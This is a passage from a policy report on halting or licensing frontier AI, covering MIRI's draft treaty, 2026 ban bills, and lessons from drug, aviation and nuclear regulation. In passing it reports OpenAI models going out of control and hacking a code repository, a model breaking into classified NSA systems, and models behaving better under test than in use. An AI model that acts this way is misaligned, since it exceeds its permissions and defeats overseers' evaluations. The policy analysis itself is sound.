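A second limit, on hardware, would require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would still own their chips and could keep running existing models. The If Anyone Builds It draft gave states 120 days to find and move everything above the limit.

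The two limits reinforce each other. By that draft's figures, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, a hidden cluster of the maximum size would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could easily evade the reporting rule, but breaking the ban within a useful time would take many more chips, which inspectors can look for.

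The third and most unusual element is a restriction on research, included because better algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs. States would control or prohibit work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many locations, and on methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force against states and groups that persist in building superintelligence.

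The agreement has no expiry date, and MIRI thinks the halt might have to last decades. MIRI suggests conditions for ending the halt, including an alignment field with a several-year record of solving problems, but leaves the details open. Officials would therefore have no test for when to lift the ban, even though they would know exactly which training runs to forbid in the first year.

### What would happen to DeepSeek-R1

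The agreement's computation limit is strict enough to bar any developer from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. MIRI estimates that R1's training used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. That is 4 percent of the computation at which California's SB 53 begins to apply and 40 percent of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, so neither law would treat R1 as a frontier model on computation alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is at five times the agreement's limit.

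People could still run R1, either in monitored facilities or on small clusters of their own, but improving it would be harder. The If Anyone Builds It draft counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which would limit an update to 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5 percent of the computation originally used to train R1. Any update above 10²² FLOP would need approval first.

The same example shows why MIRI wants to restrict research. Without research controls, a fixed compute threshold would slow progress but not stop it. MIRI cites a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match R1 within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit about 15 months after R1's release, a date that passed in the spring of 2026. After about five and a half years, matching R1 would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer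 would not have to tell anyone.

### From a joint declaration to a ban

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign this text from a standing start. Appendix C of *An International Agreement* sketches a path in six stages, which MIRI calls a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or election systems. Both countries begin to track chips and research, and fund early work on verification.
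2. Senior officials get secure communication channels. Once a year, each side confidentially tells the other what its most consequential systems can do, what hardware they run on and where its data centers are. Each also gives notice of very large training runs. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
3. The two governments negotiate the training ban, the chip controls and the research restrictions, and test methods of checking how chips are used.
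4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and scientists use the halt to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

The ban comes only in stage 4. The earlier stages have much in common with Belfield's path, including notifications, disclosures and pilot tests of verification. The main differences are that MIRI starts with the two rivals, whereas Belfield expects China to stay outside, and that MIRI's early steps all prepare for a prohibition whose text already exists.

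Appendix C gives no dates and no condition for moving from one stage to the next. These omissions matter more here than in a gradual plan, because the benefit of halting first depends on halting soon. The American and Chinese governments have only recently opened a dialogue on AI, which puts them at the beginning of stage 1 at best.

### Building the off switch before deciding to use it

MIRI has a second proposal for governments that are not ready to halt dangerous AI development. They would build what MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects and verify that nobody is continuing them. Building the off switch could take years, so MIRI wants governments to start before they agree that they will need it.

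Appendix B of *An International Agreement* lists much of the needed preparation among its immediate steps. Governments would locate AI chips and data centers, develop chips that can report their location and type of work, open hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and train people in verification. In the United States, an interagency group would plan the chip technology and a standing team would assess new models.

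A disaster or near miss might prompt governments to order a short pause, which they could use to prepare a longer moratorium. The United States might even pause alone at first, if it were confident that other countries' systems were not yet dangerous. But MIRI cautions that a catastrophe might come without any earlier warning. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a conditional treaty, under which states would halt development only if the risks proved unacceptable.

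MIRI compares halting dangerous development with three alternatives: an American national project to reach superintelligence first, a light-touch policy that leaves decisions to companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. It rejects the national project mainly because the winner would still not know how to control what it had built.

The power to shut down AI systems has wider appeal than a ban on developing them. *Radical Optionality* assumes that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, but still recommends building institutional capacity early. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the federal government order the shutdown of rogue models. According to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026),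 they acted after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code. Moran also said that AI should keep advancing, a position few supporters of a moratorium would take.

Their bill covers only part of what MIRI means by an off switch. A legal power to turn off an American model does not help detect whether a laboratory elsewhere is training another one. Detection requires verification technology, which is slow to develop. The off switch is therefore the most useful element of the prohibition-first plans for an undecided government, which can start this work now and still benefit from it if it later chooses licensing.

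Some supporters of a ban dislike the compromise. The If Anyone Builds It draft advises against smaller steps that would only keep the option of a shutdown open, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

### Support for a ban in 2026

Support for a halt has moved from researchers' statements into legislatures. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then organize a treaty on the principle of "trust but verify". He believes monitoring is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and satellites can see large data centers. He also points to the unusual alliance of Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, who both backed a call for prohibition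 in the fall of 2025.

In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In a commentary for the defense institute RUSI, Lord Browne (2026) compared the danger with that of nuclear weapons, which the world has survived partly by luck. He expects no second chance with AI beyond human control.

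Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Senator Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued rules, and then require federal approval before release. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass Congress.

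Unlike the MIRI agreement, the bill sets a condition for ending the pause. It also gives developers a strong reason to help set up the regulator, because they cannot continue their most advanced work until it is running. Under a gradual plan, developers gain from every month in which the regulator has no staff. However, the bill would give them an equally strong reason to press for hasty rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, this one includes AGI, and prosecutors could argue that it covers some models already on sale. A law that carries prison sentences needs a more precise definition, such as one based on a compute threshold or a list of specific capabilities.

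### How well the objections hold

The most obvious objection is that governments do not want a halt. MIRI agrees that the political will is missing, but argues in the *Summary* that many policies look impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion, and that a draft should be ready by then.

This is a good reason to write the draft, but it has been less accurate as a forecast, because alarming events in 2026 mostly led to narrower measures. Miotti recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Trump responded with an executive order on voluntary reviews. The OpenAI incident led to a bill to switch models off. A larger shock might have a larger effect, but planners should not count on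 a crisis leading to a treaty. One country also can't do much alone. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

MIRI concedes that a halt would also mean giving up benefits, losing America's lead, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the agreement's researchers, estimates that the AI industry is perhaps 30 times the size of the market for ozone-depleting gases that governments phased out. The speaker replies that superintelligence would be a poor prize because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it would destroy its owner too.

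That answer persuades only people who already expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable. Everyone else must decide how much certain benefit to give up to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. MIRI regards a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone could accept that figure and still agree with *Radical Optionality* that the benefits will "likely" outweigh the risks, since there would be a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the odds than about whether a good average outcome justifies a 10 percent risk of an irreversible one.

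MIRI's exemptions reduce the loss less than they might seem to. Existing models and narrow systems for medicine or driving would stay available, but improvements in general-purpose agents would stop. Leahy and Alfour, who favor prohibition, note that these agents are increasingly useful in mathematics.

How much a halt sacrifices also depends on how long it lasts. Some researchers hope a short pause would be enough because AI could do most of the alignment research itself. MIRI answers that early human-level systems may be untrustworthy, or not clever enough to solve the problem, and that leaders could shorten a long halt later. But relaxing the agreement takes consensus in the council, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other had decided it was safe to end it.

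Critics also fear concentrated power and surveillance. MIRI admits that governments could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argues that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules in another proposal, Plan A, and guesses that their direct effect would be to raise chip prices by a few percent.

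These replies are fairly convincing for chip controls, since few individuals own $500,000 of AI hardware and governments already track more ordinary goods. They are less convincing for research controls, under which officials would question scientists about their ideas and could forbid publication. They also barely address the position of other countries. Under the MIRI agreement, India or France would accept inspections and limits under rules that only the United States and China could amend. The 15-seat council was a better answer to that objection, and a government drafting such a treaty today would have good reason to return to something like it.

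The most serious technical objection is that verification gets harder as dangerous models need less computation. If the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, the 16-chip limit has to fall just as fast to give the same protection. It would fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years. MIRI rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers after three and a half to five years. MIRI considers monitoring home computers undesirable and doubts that it is possible.

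The halt then depends on the research ban. A reader of Persuasion objected that nobody outside a building can tell what the AI scientists inside are working on. MIRI answers that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant experts, and that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services could reveal a secret program. Those methods might expose a large program, but a small group that discovers a better algorithm needs few people and, for its first experiments, few chips. MIRI cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, as much as two ordinary years of progress.

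Miotti argues that the decay is a reason to act quickly, since monitoring may become impossible within a few years. He is right that delay makes a ban harder to verify. But the decay would continue under a treaty unless the research ban worked nearly everywhere, so starting early would more reliably provide years of protection than the decades MIRI has in mind.

Delay has already changed what a ban would have to cover. MIRI drafted its agreement to limit training while preserving "current, safe AI applications", but *An International Agreement* warns that once a model could cause catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use. If Miotti's account of Mythos is accurate, some models are close to that point. A treaty drafted now would need rules on who may run the most capable existing systems, and inspectors would have to enforce those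 rules on clusters too small to be covered by the 2025 limits.

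## Creating a national regulator: how drugs, aviation and nuclear power did it

Belfield's gradual plan and the prohibition-first plans both need a national agency that can examine a frontier developer and refuse it permission to continue. The United States has built similar agencies before. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most common example in debates about strict AI regulation, but the regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors faced many of the same choices. The three gained their powers in different orders. Drug regulators gained theirs gradually over half a century, while aviation regulators had strong powers almost from the start. Nuclear regulation began with a ban on private activity, which was later relaxed into licensing.

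### Drugs: from honest labels to proof

Congress passed the first general drug law, the Pure Food and Drugs Act, in 1906. It prohibited mislabeled and adulterated medicines, but companies did not have to tell the government anything before selling a drug (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Officials could remove a product only by proving that its label was false and misleading. After the government seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about whether a medicine worked.

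Congress closed that gap in 1912, but only for claims intended to defraud the buyer, so officials had to prove that the seller knew they were false. A former shirt salesman marketed Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The government presented death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found in his favor.

In 1933 the FDA asked for a new law. The agency toured the country with an exhibition of dangerous products, which a reporter nicknamed the Chamber of Horrors, but makers of patent medicines fought the bill and it stalled. Then, in 1937, 107 people, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the manufacturer had broken only one rule, which reserved the word "elixir" for drugs containing ethanol. Congress passed the new law in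 1938. It required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it and allowed inspectors to enter their factories.

This first approval system had a serious weakness because it approved drugs automatically if the FDA did not act on an application within a set time. The trade magazine PharmTech reports that the agency received more than 1,200 applications in the first year, so a shortage of reviewers could have let an unsafe drug through by default.

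Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, after the press reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sleeping pill had caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence behind many medicines, and thalidomide gave Congress a reason to act. From then on, companies had to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, get the FDA's explicit approval, and report harmful side effects.

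So a disaster abroad and a near miss at home were enough to strengthen the law. In both 1938 and 1962, legislators had been working on the subject for years before the public took an interest. That supports MIRI's advice to have a draft ready for a crisis, although in both cases the draft extended the powers of an existing agency. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, argues that the FDA met steep resistance at every stage and became a fixture because it could respond to health crises and prevent them.

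### Aviation: an industry that asked for rules

According to the official history of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), leaders of the American aviation industry believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. At their urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules, so the first law already brought in approval before use. Careful airlines had good reason to want these rules, because a competitor's crash could frighten their customers too. AI Now Institute similarly argues that AI rules can stop one reckless company from tarnishing a whole market.

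The Commerce Department also had to promote air commerce, and several crashes made the public doubt its oversight. One in 1931 killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and another in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting. In 1938 Congress moved aviation to an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. Two years later, President Franklin Roosevelt returned certification and safety enforcement to the Commerce Department and gave safety rulemaking, accident investigation and the regulation of airlines' business to a new Civil Aeronautics Board.

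Air traffic more than doubled after the Second World War, but the government did little about the risk of midair collisions. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress took two more years to create a stronger agency. FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* attributes the eventual urgency partly to two collisions between civil and military aircraft in the spring of 1958, and another FAA history adds that jet airliners were about to enter service. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill in May, President Dwight Eisenhower signed it in August, and the independent Federal Aviation Agency opened on December 31. It became today's FAA in 1967, when it joined the new Department of Transportation. Since then, a separate National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents, so the agency that certified an aircraft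 does not have to judge its own work after a crash.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it appointed individual employees of manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. Under a 2005 rule, it began authorizing whole organizations instead, and companies gained more say over which of their employees would act for the government.

Boeing certified much of its 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about it to assess it independently. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after most other countries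 had done so. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

The crashes are often cited as an example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A simpler problem is that an agency that delegates too much may no longer know enough to decide what it can safely delegate, which would be dangerous even if its officials were incorruptible. Still, flying became very safe during decades of delegation, so delegation can work.

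### Nuclear power: promoter and regulator in one

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was stricter than any licensing law because it did not allow private commercial use of nuclear technology. Mainly for military reasons, it made the technology a virtual government monopoly under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress opened the field to companies in 1954, without any accident to prompt it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) attributes the change mostly to a desire to show that atomic energy had peaceful benefits and to keep America's lead over Britain and the Soviet Union in what one AEC commissioner called a "nuclear power race".

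The 1954 law made the AEC responsible for developing weapons, promoting private nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. A utility first needed a construction permit, which the AEC could grant if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe. After construction, the utility needed a license to load fuel and start the reactor. This two-step process let companies build while engineers were still studying safety questions. It also meant that a company would already have spent heavily on a plant by the time the AEC might have to refuse the operating license.

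In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex and less familiar type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners approved the permit anyway, by three votes to one, and added the word "conditional". Their chairman had already told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. When the governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, the AEC refused to provide it.

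Congressional staff considered dividing the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would find it hard to recruit qualified people. Senator Clinton Anderson instead attached three reforms to a bill the industry badly wanted, under which the government would insure reactor owners for $500 million on top of the $60 million that private insurers would cover. The reforms gave the expert panel a basis in law, made its reports on license applications public, and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked them but accepted them to save the insurance. AI companies that want uniform national rules give legislators a similar opportunity to bargain.

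By the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had lost much of the public's trust. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which one critic compared to letting a fox guard the henhouse. Small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might fail. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had drained the original coolant, without reaching the core. The test equipment was very different from a real power reactor, so the results were far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. It had also diverted money from safety research on existing reactors to developing breeder reactors.

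The immediate cause of the split was a desire to build reactors faster. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, President Richard Nixon asked Congress to create an agency that could concentrate on licensing. By then, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation should be separated, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Gerald Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the NRC opened the following January alongside a separate research agency, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in *Atomic Fission*.

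Independence did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half of a reactor core to melt. Regulators had focused on the danger of a large pipe breaking and paid much less attention to small failures. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but according to Walker nobody had put the information together. After the accident, the NRC created an office to analyze operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

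### What unlocked each power

The table arranges the main steps by type of power, with the trigger in parentheses.

| Power | Drugs | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and inspection | 1938: factory inspections (elixir deaths); 1962: reports of side effects (thalidomide) | 1938: separate board for crash investigations (fatal crashes) | After 1979: analysis of operating data and more resident inspectors (Three Mile Island) |
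| Binding standards | 1906: purity, strength and labeling (dangerous remedies) | 1926: air traffic rules (industry's request) | 1957: radiation limits for licensed companies (opening to private business) |
| Removal or prohibition | 1906: legal action against mislabeled drugs (dangerous remedies) | 1926: suspension of certificates (industry's request) | 1946: no private commercial use (military secrecy) |
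| Approval before use | 1938: safety (elixir deaths); 1962: effectiveness, with explicit approval (thalidomide) | 1926: aircraft and pilots (industry's request) | 1954: construction permits and operating licenses (international rivalry) |
| Separate safety agency | 1930: FDA replaces the Bureau of Chemistry (administrative change) | 1938 (fatal crashes); 1958 (midair collisions) | 1975 (energy crisis and distrust of the AEC) |
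| Years from first law to approval before use | 32, or 56 until approval had to be explicit | 0 | 8 |

In the cases in this table, disasters did more to extend or reorganize existing agencies than to create new ones. Licensing of aircraft and reactors began without a disaster, and the Grand Canyon collision did not produce a new agency by itself. Industry's attitude explains more of the difference in speed than disasters do. Aviation companies needed public confidence before they could grow, whereas sellers of worthless medicines had nothing to gain from having them tested.

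The AI industry has both sought and opposed regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. A year later, the AI Now Institute reported that Silicon Valley's venture capitalists were uniting behind deregulation. The White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). If frontier AI regulation followed the same timetable as drug regulation, approval before release would begin in 2057, 32 years after California's 2025 law.

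The delay would matter because approval is far more powerful than the lower rungs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A drug company has to test its drugs the way the regulator wants because it needs the results to get them to market. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since new drugs earn more than old ones and each will need approval. Frontier developers probably have the same incentive because they release new models so often.

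A regulator's influence over a company fades after its product goes on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. Fines are a poor substitute for this influence because, as the AI Now Institute observes, rich technology companies often treat them as an ordinary budget item.

### One agency or several

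Much of AI regulation does not need a new agency. The FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style testing suits particular applications best, because testers can check whether a product is safe and does what the seller claims. A general-purpose model is harder to test this way, since nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. For those models, AI Now suggests borrowing from how financial regulators deal with systemic risk.

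This favors leaving medical devices and cars with their current regulators and creating a new regulator for frontier models. The regulators would have to share information. A medical regulator cannot properly evaluate a diagnostic tool unless the developer of the underlying model has documented how it built the model, so the frontier regulator should be able to require that documentation.

Drafters also have to decide how broad a regulator's mandate should be. In the 1960s, nuclear plants discharged warm water that could harm fish, and critics urged the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to intervene. The AEC answered that the law gave it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. Congress eventually extended that authority, but by then the dispute had helped turn environmentalists against nuclear power. An AI agency with a mandate limited to biological weapons and cyberattacks could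 likewise lack the authority to act when a different danger appeared.

Safety and promotion are the hardest functions to separate at the start. The AEC's history is a strong argument against giving both to the body that decides on releases. Walker finds that its officials considered industrial growth a more immediate need than safety, though he does not accuse them of ignoring safety. Safety questions were easier to postpone than reactors, because Congress could see when a reactor had not been built. Like the aviation regulators of 1926, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its name covers innovation as well as standards.

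The staffing problem that discouraged a split in 1956 could recur, because people who understand a young technology usually want to build it. One compromise is to start the regulator inside an existing department and set the date of its separation in the law that creates it. Nuclear power had no such date, and the split came 18 years after congressional staff first studied it.

Accident investigation is easier to separate from a regulator's other functions, and there is less reason to delay it. An independent board could examine AI incidents without any power to approve models, and its findings would be useful even if Congress never introduced licensing. Judging by Three Mile Island, the board should study near misses as well as accidents.

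### Government testers or private ones

A regulator can test models itself or rely on private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American ones in high-risk industries. They divided each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies do more of this work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

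For AI, Stein and colleagues want government staff to take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that involve examining a model's internals. Private auditors could check companies' management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model's answers.

The division is reasonable, but the study shows only who audits in each industry, not how well. The 737 MAX crashes happened in aviation, which the study treats as an example of strong public involvement. Besides specifying which audits are public, a law on AI auditing should therefore let the regulator take back any task it has delegated, require developers to report changes made after a test, and stop them from choosing or punishing the individuals who certify their models. The regulator also has to repeat some private tests with its own staff, or it will lose the ability to tell a good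 audit from a bad one.

### Staff and money

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, though they call the figure a rough first approximation. Regulators of other industries employ many more. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. The FDA's drug center grew from a one-man laboratory in the early 1900s to more than 2,200 employees by 2006. An AI agency could also begin small, but it should not have much more power than its staff can exercise.

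An AI regulator that pays ordinary government salaries is at a disadvantage in hiring people who could work at a leading AI company. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1995 by exempting the FAA from some civil service rules. The agency designed its own personnel system to hire faster, and from 1998 it tested pay bands based on salaries for similar jobs in government and industry. Older regulators still struggle to recruit. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC additional tools to strengthen its workforce, according to NRC's *Governing Legislation*. An AI law could include exemptions like the FAA's from the start. Higher pay will not stop officials from leaving for the companies they regulated, a long-standing problem at the FDA, so the law should also temporarily restrict such moves.

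A regulator also needs money to pay its staff. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the review of their applications, and in return the FDA has committed to deadlines. The fees allowed it to increase its reviewing staff by 60 percent, and by 2002 it aimed to finish all reviews of new drugs within ten months. Meadows, writing in the FDA's own magazine, presents this as a success. The AI Now Institute is more critical because the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives those companies leverage over the agency.

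Industry funding is also an issue in current American plans. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a frontier AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy experts compare company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want neutral funding for the standards that define a safe model and industry funding for shared testing tools.

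Stein and colleagues recommend funding the regulator with a mixture of public money and industry fees. It would be safest for Congress to set a compulsory fee and give companies no say in how the regulator spends it. Companies should also have to keep paying the fee when the regulator rejects a model or misses a deadline, so that the regulator is not rewarded for approving models.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. The law would also have to specify what happens if the testers need longer. If models are approved automatically when the agency misses the deadline, it will start with the same weakness that Congress tolerated at the FDA for 24 years.

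### Limits of the comparison

Drug and aircraft regulators approve well-defined products. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model and a customer can connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these changes make it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one, or whether an incident involving one version is evidence about another. An AI regulator would therefore need rules for re-testing modified models, which the FDA can mostly do without. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about a clinical trial's result or a plane's airworthiness.

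Unknown dangers are even harder to test for. Toxicologists know to check the liver because many drugs strain it, whereas AI testers mostly examine scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use. However, early nuclear regulators licensed plants case by case even though they knew little about how reactor materials would behave over time. The chairman of their expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

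Judgment of that kind can easily become arbitrary. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House's review process had led to models being withheld and later released, with no explanation of what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe. It called this an "FDA for AI" in practice. Publishing the reasons for each decision would answer part of the complaint, and Anderson's 1957 reforms are a useful precedent.

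The older regulators also learned a great deal from accidents because the accidents were visible to everyone. Investigators could recover a wreck or trace a batch of poisoned medicine. It may be hard to prove that an AI model contributed to a fraud or an attack, so the harm could grow for years without creating pressure for a new law. This is less true of the most dramatic incidents, such as the OpenAI break-in that prompted the AI Kill Switch Act.

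The choice of which regulators to cite is also biased. The FDA and the FAA make attractive models because they survived and their industries prospered. A fairer comparison would include licensing systems that protected established companies without making anyone safer, and industries that became safe without licensing. It would also count the harm caused by waiting for approval, which is difficult because people who died waiting for a good drug are usually harder to identify than the victims of a bad one. The bias is only partial, since the AEC performed badly enough for Congress to abolish it, and AI Now Institute itself cites the FDA as an example of regulatory hurdles reducing competition.

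Researchers still disagree about whether the science of testing has to come before the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation could become workable after more experimentation with weaker rules and better evaluations. *Certified Safe* likewise recommends seven preparatory steps, three of them urgent, before approval regulation covers frontier models. The AI Now Institute instead emphasizes that companies learned how their drugs worked because the FDA would not let them sell without evidence.

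The history of drug regulation gives some support to both. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, when controlled trials were still developing, and waited until 1962 to require proof that a drug worked. An AI regulator could likewise start by refusing models that fail a few well-understood tests, such as whether they give substantial help with a biological weapon, and add broader requirements as evaluators learn to measure more.

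## Giving a United States regulator power to stop a model

In December 2026, no American regulator had clear legal power to block a frontier model, even one that had failed a well-understood test. Developers let officials test their models and have promised to hire auditors, but these arrangements are voluntary. Their legal duties come from state laws and mostly concern publishing and reporting. Several bills in Congress would authorize orders to stop a model. The bills differ most in what an official would have to prove before issuing one.

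### Powers the president already has

A president who wanted to act before Congress did would have to borrow a statute that Congress wrote for something else.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defense contracts ahead of other work, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and collect information about industries that matter to national defense. Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require reports on large training runs, so it can support the most limited kind of regulation. It is a poor basis for a stop order because its purpose is to secure production. Officials could displace a training run by claiming the data center's capacity for defense work, but the developer would almost certainly sue.

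The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025 the department extended this requirement to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A revived rule could keep a model's weights inside the country, but the developer could still run the model there and sell access to Americans.

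Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act exempts trade in "informational materials", and lawyers would try to extend that exception to model weights. It suits a Chinese company's AI service much better than an American model sold to American customers, although American developers are the ones an American regulator would most need to control.

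Courts have also limited this kind of improvisation. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that no statute had given him the power. A president who stretched one of these acts might halt a model for days or weeks before a judge intervened. That could be very valuable in an emergency, but it would not be a workable basis for a regulator.

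### What the states require

The binding law is state law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes in California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law gives state officials no way to keep a model off the market. A developer could therefore follow its own published framework, file every required report and still release a dangerous model.

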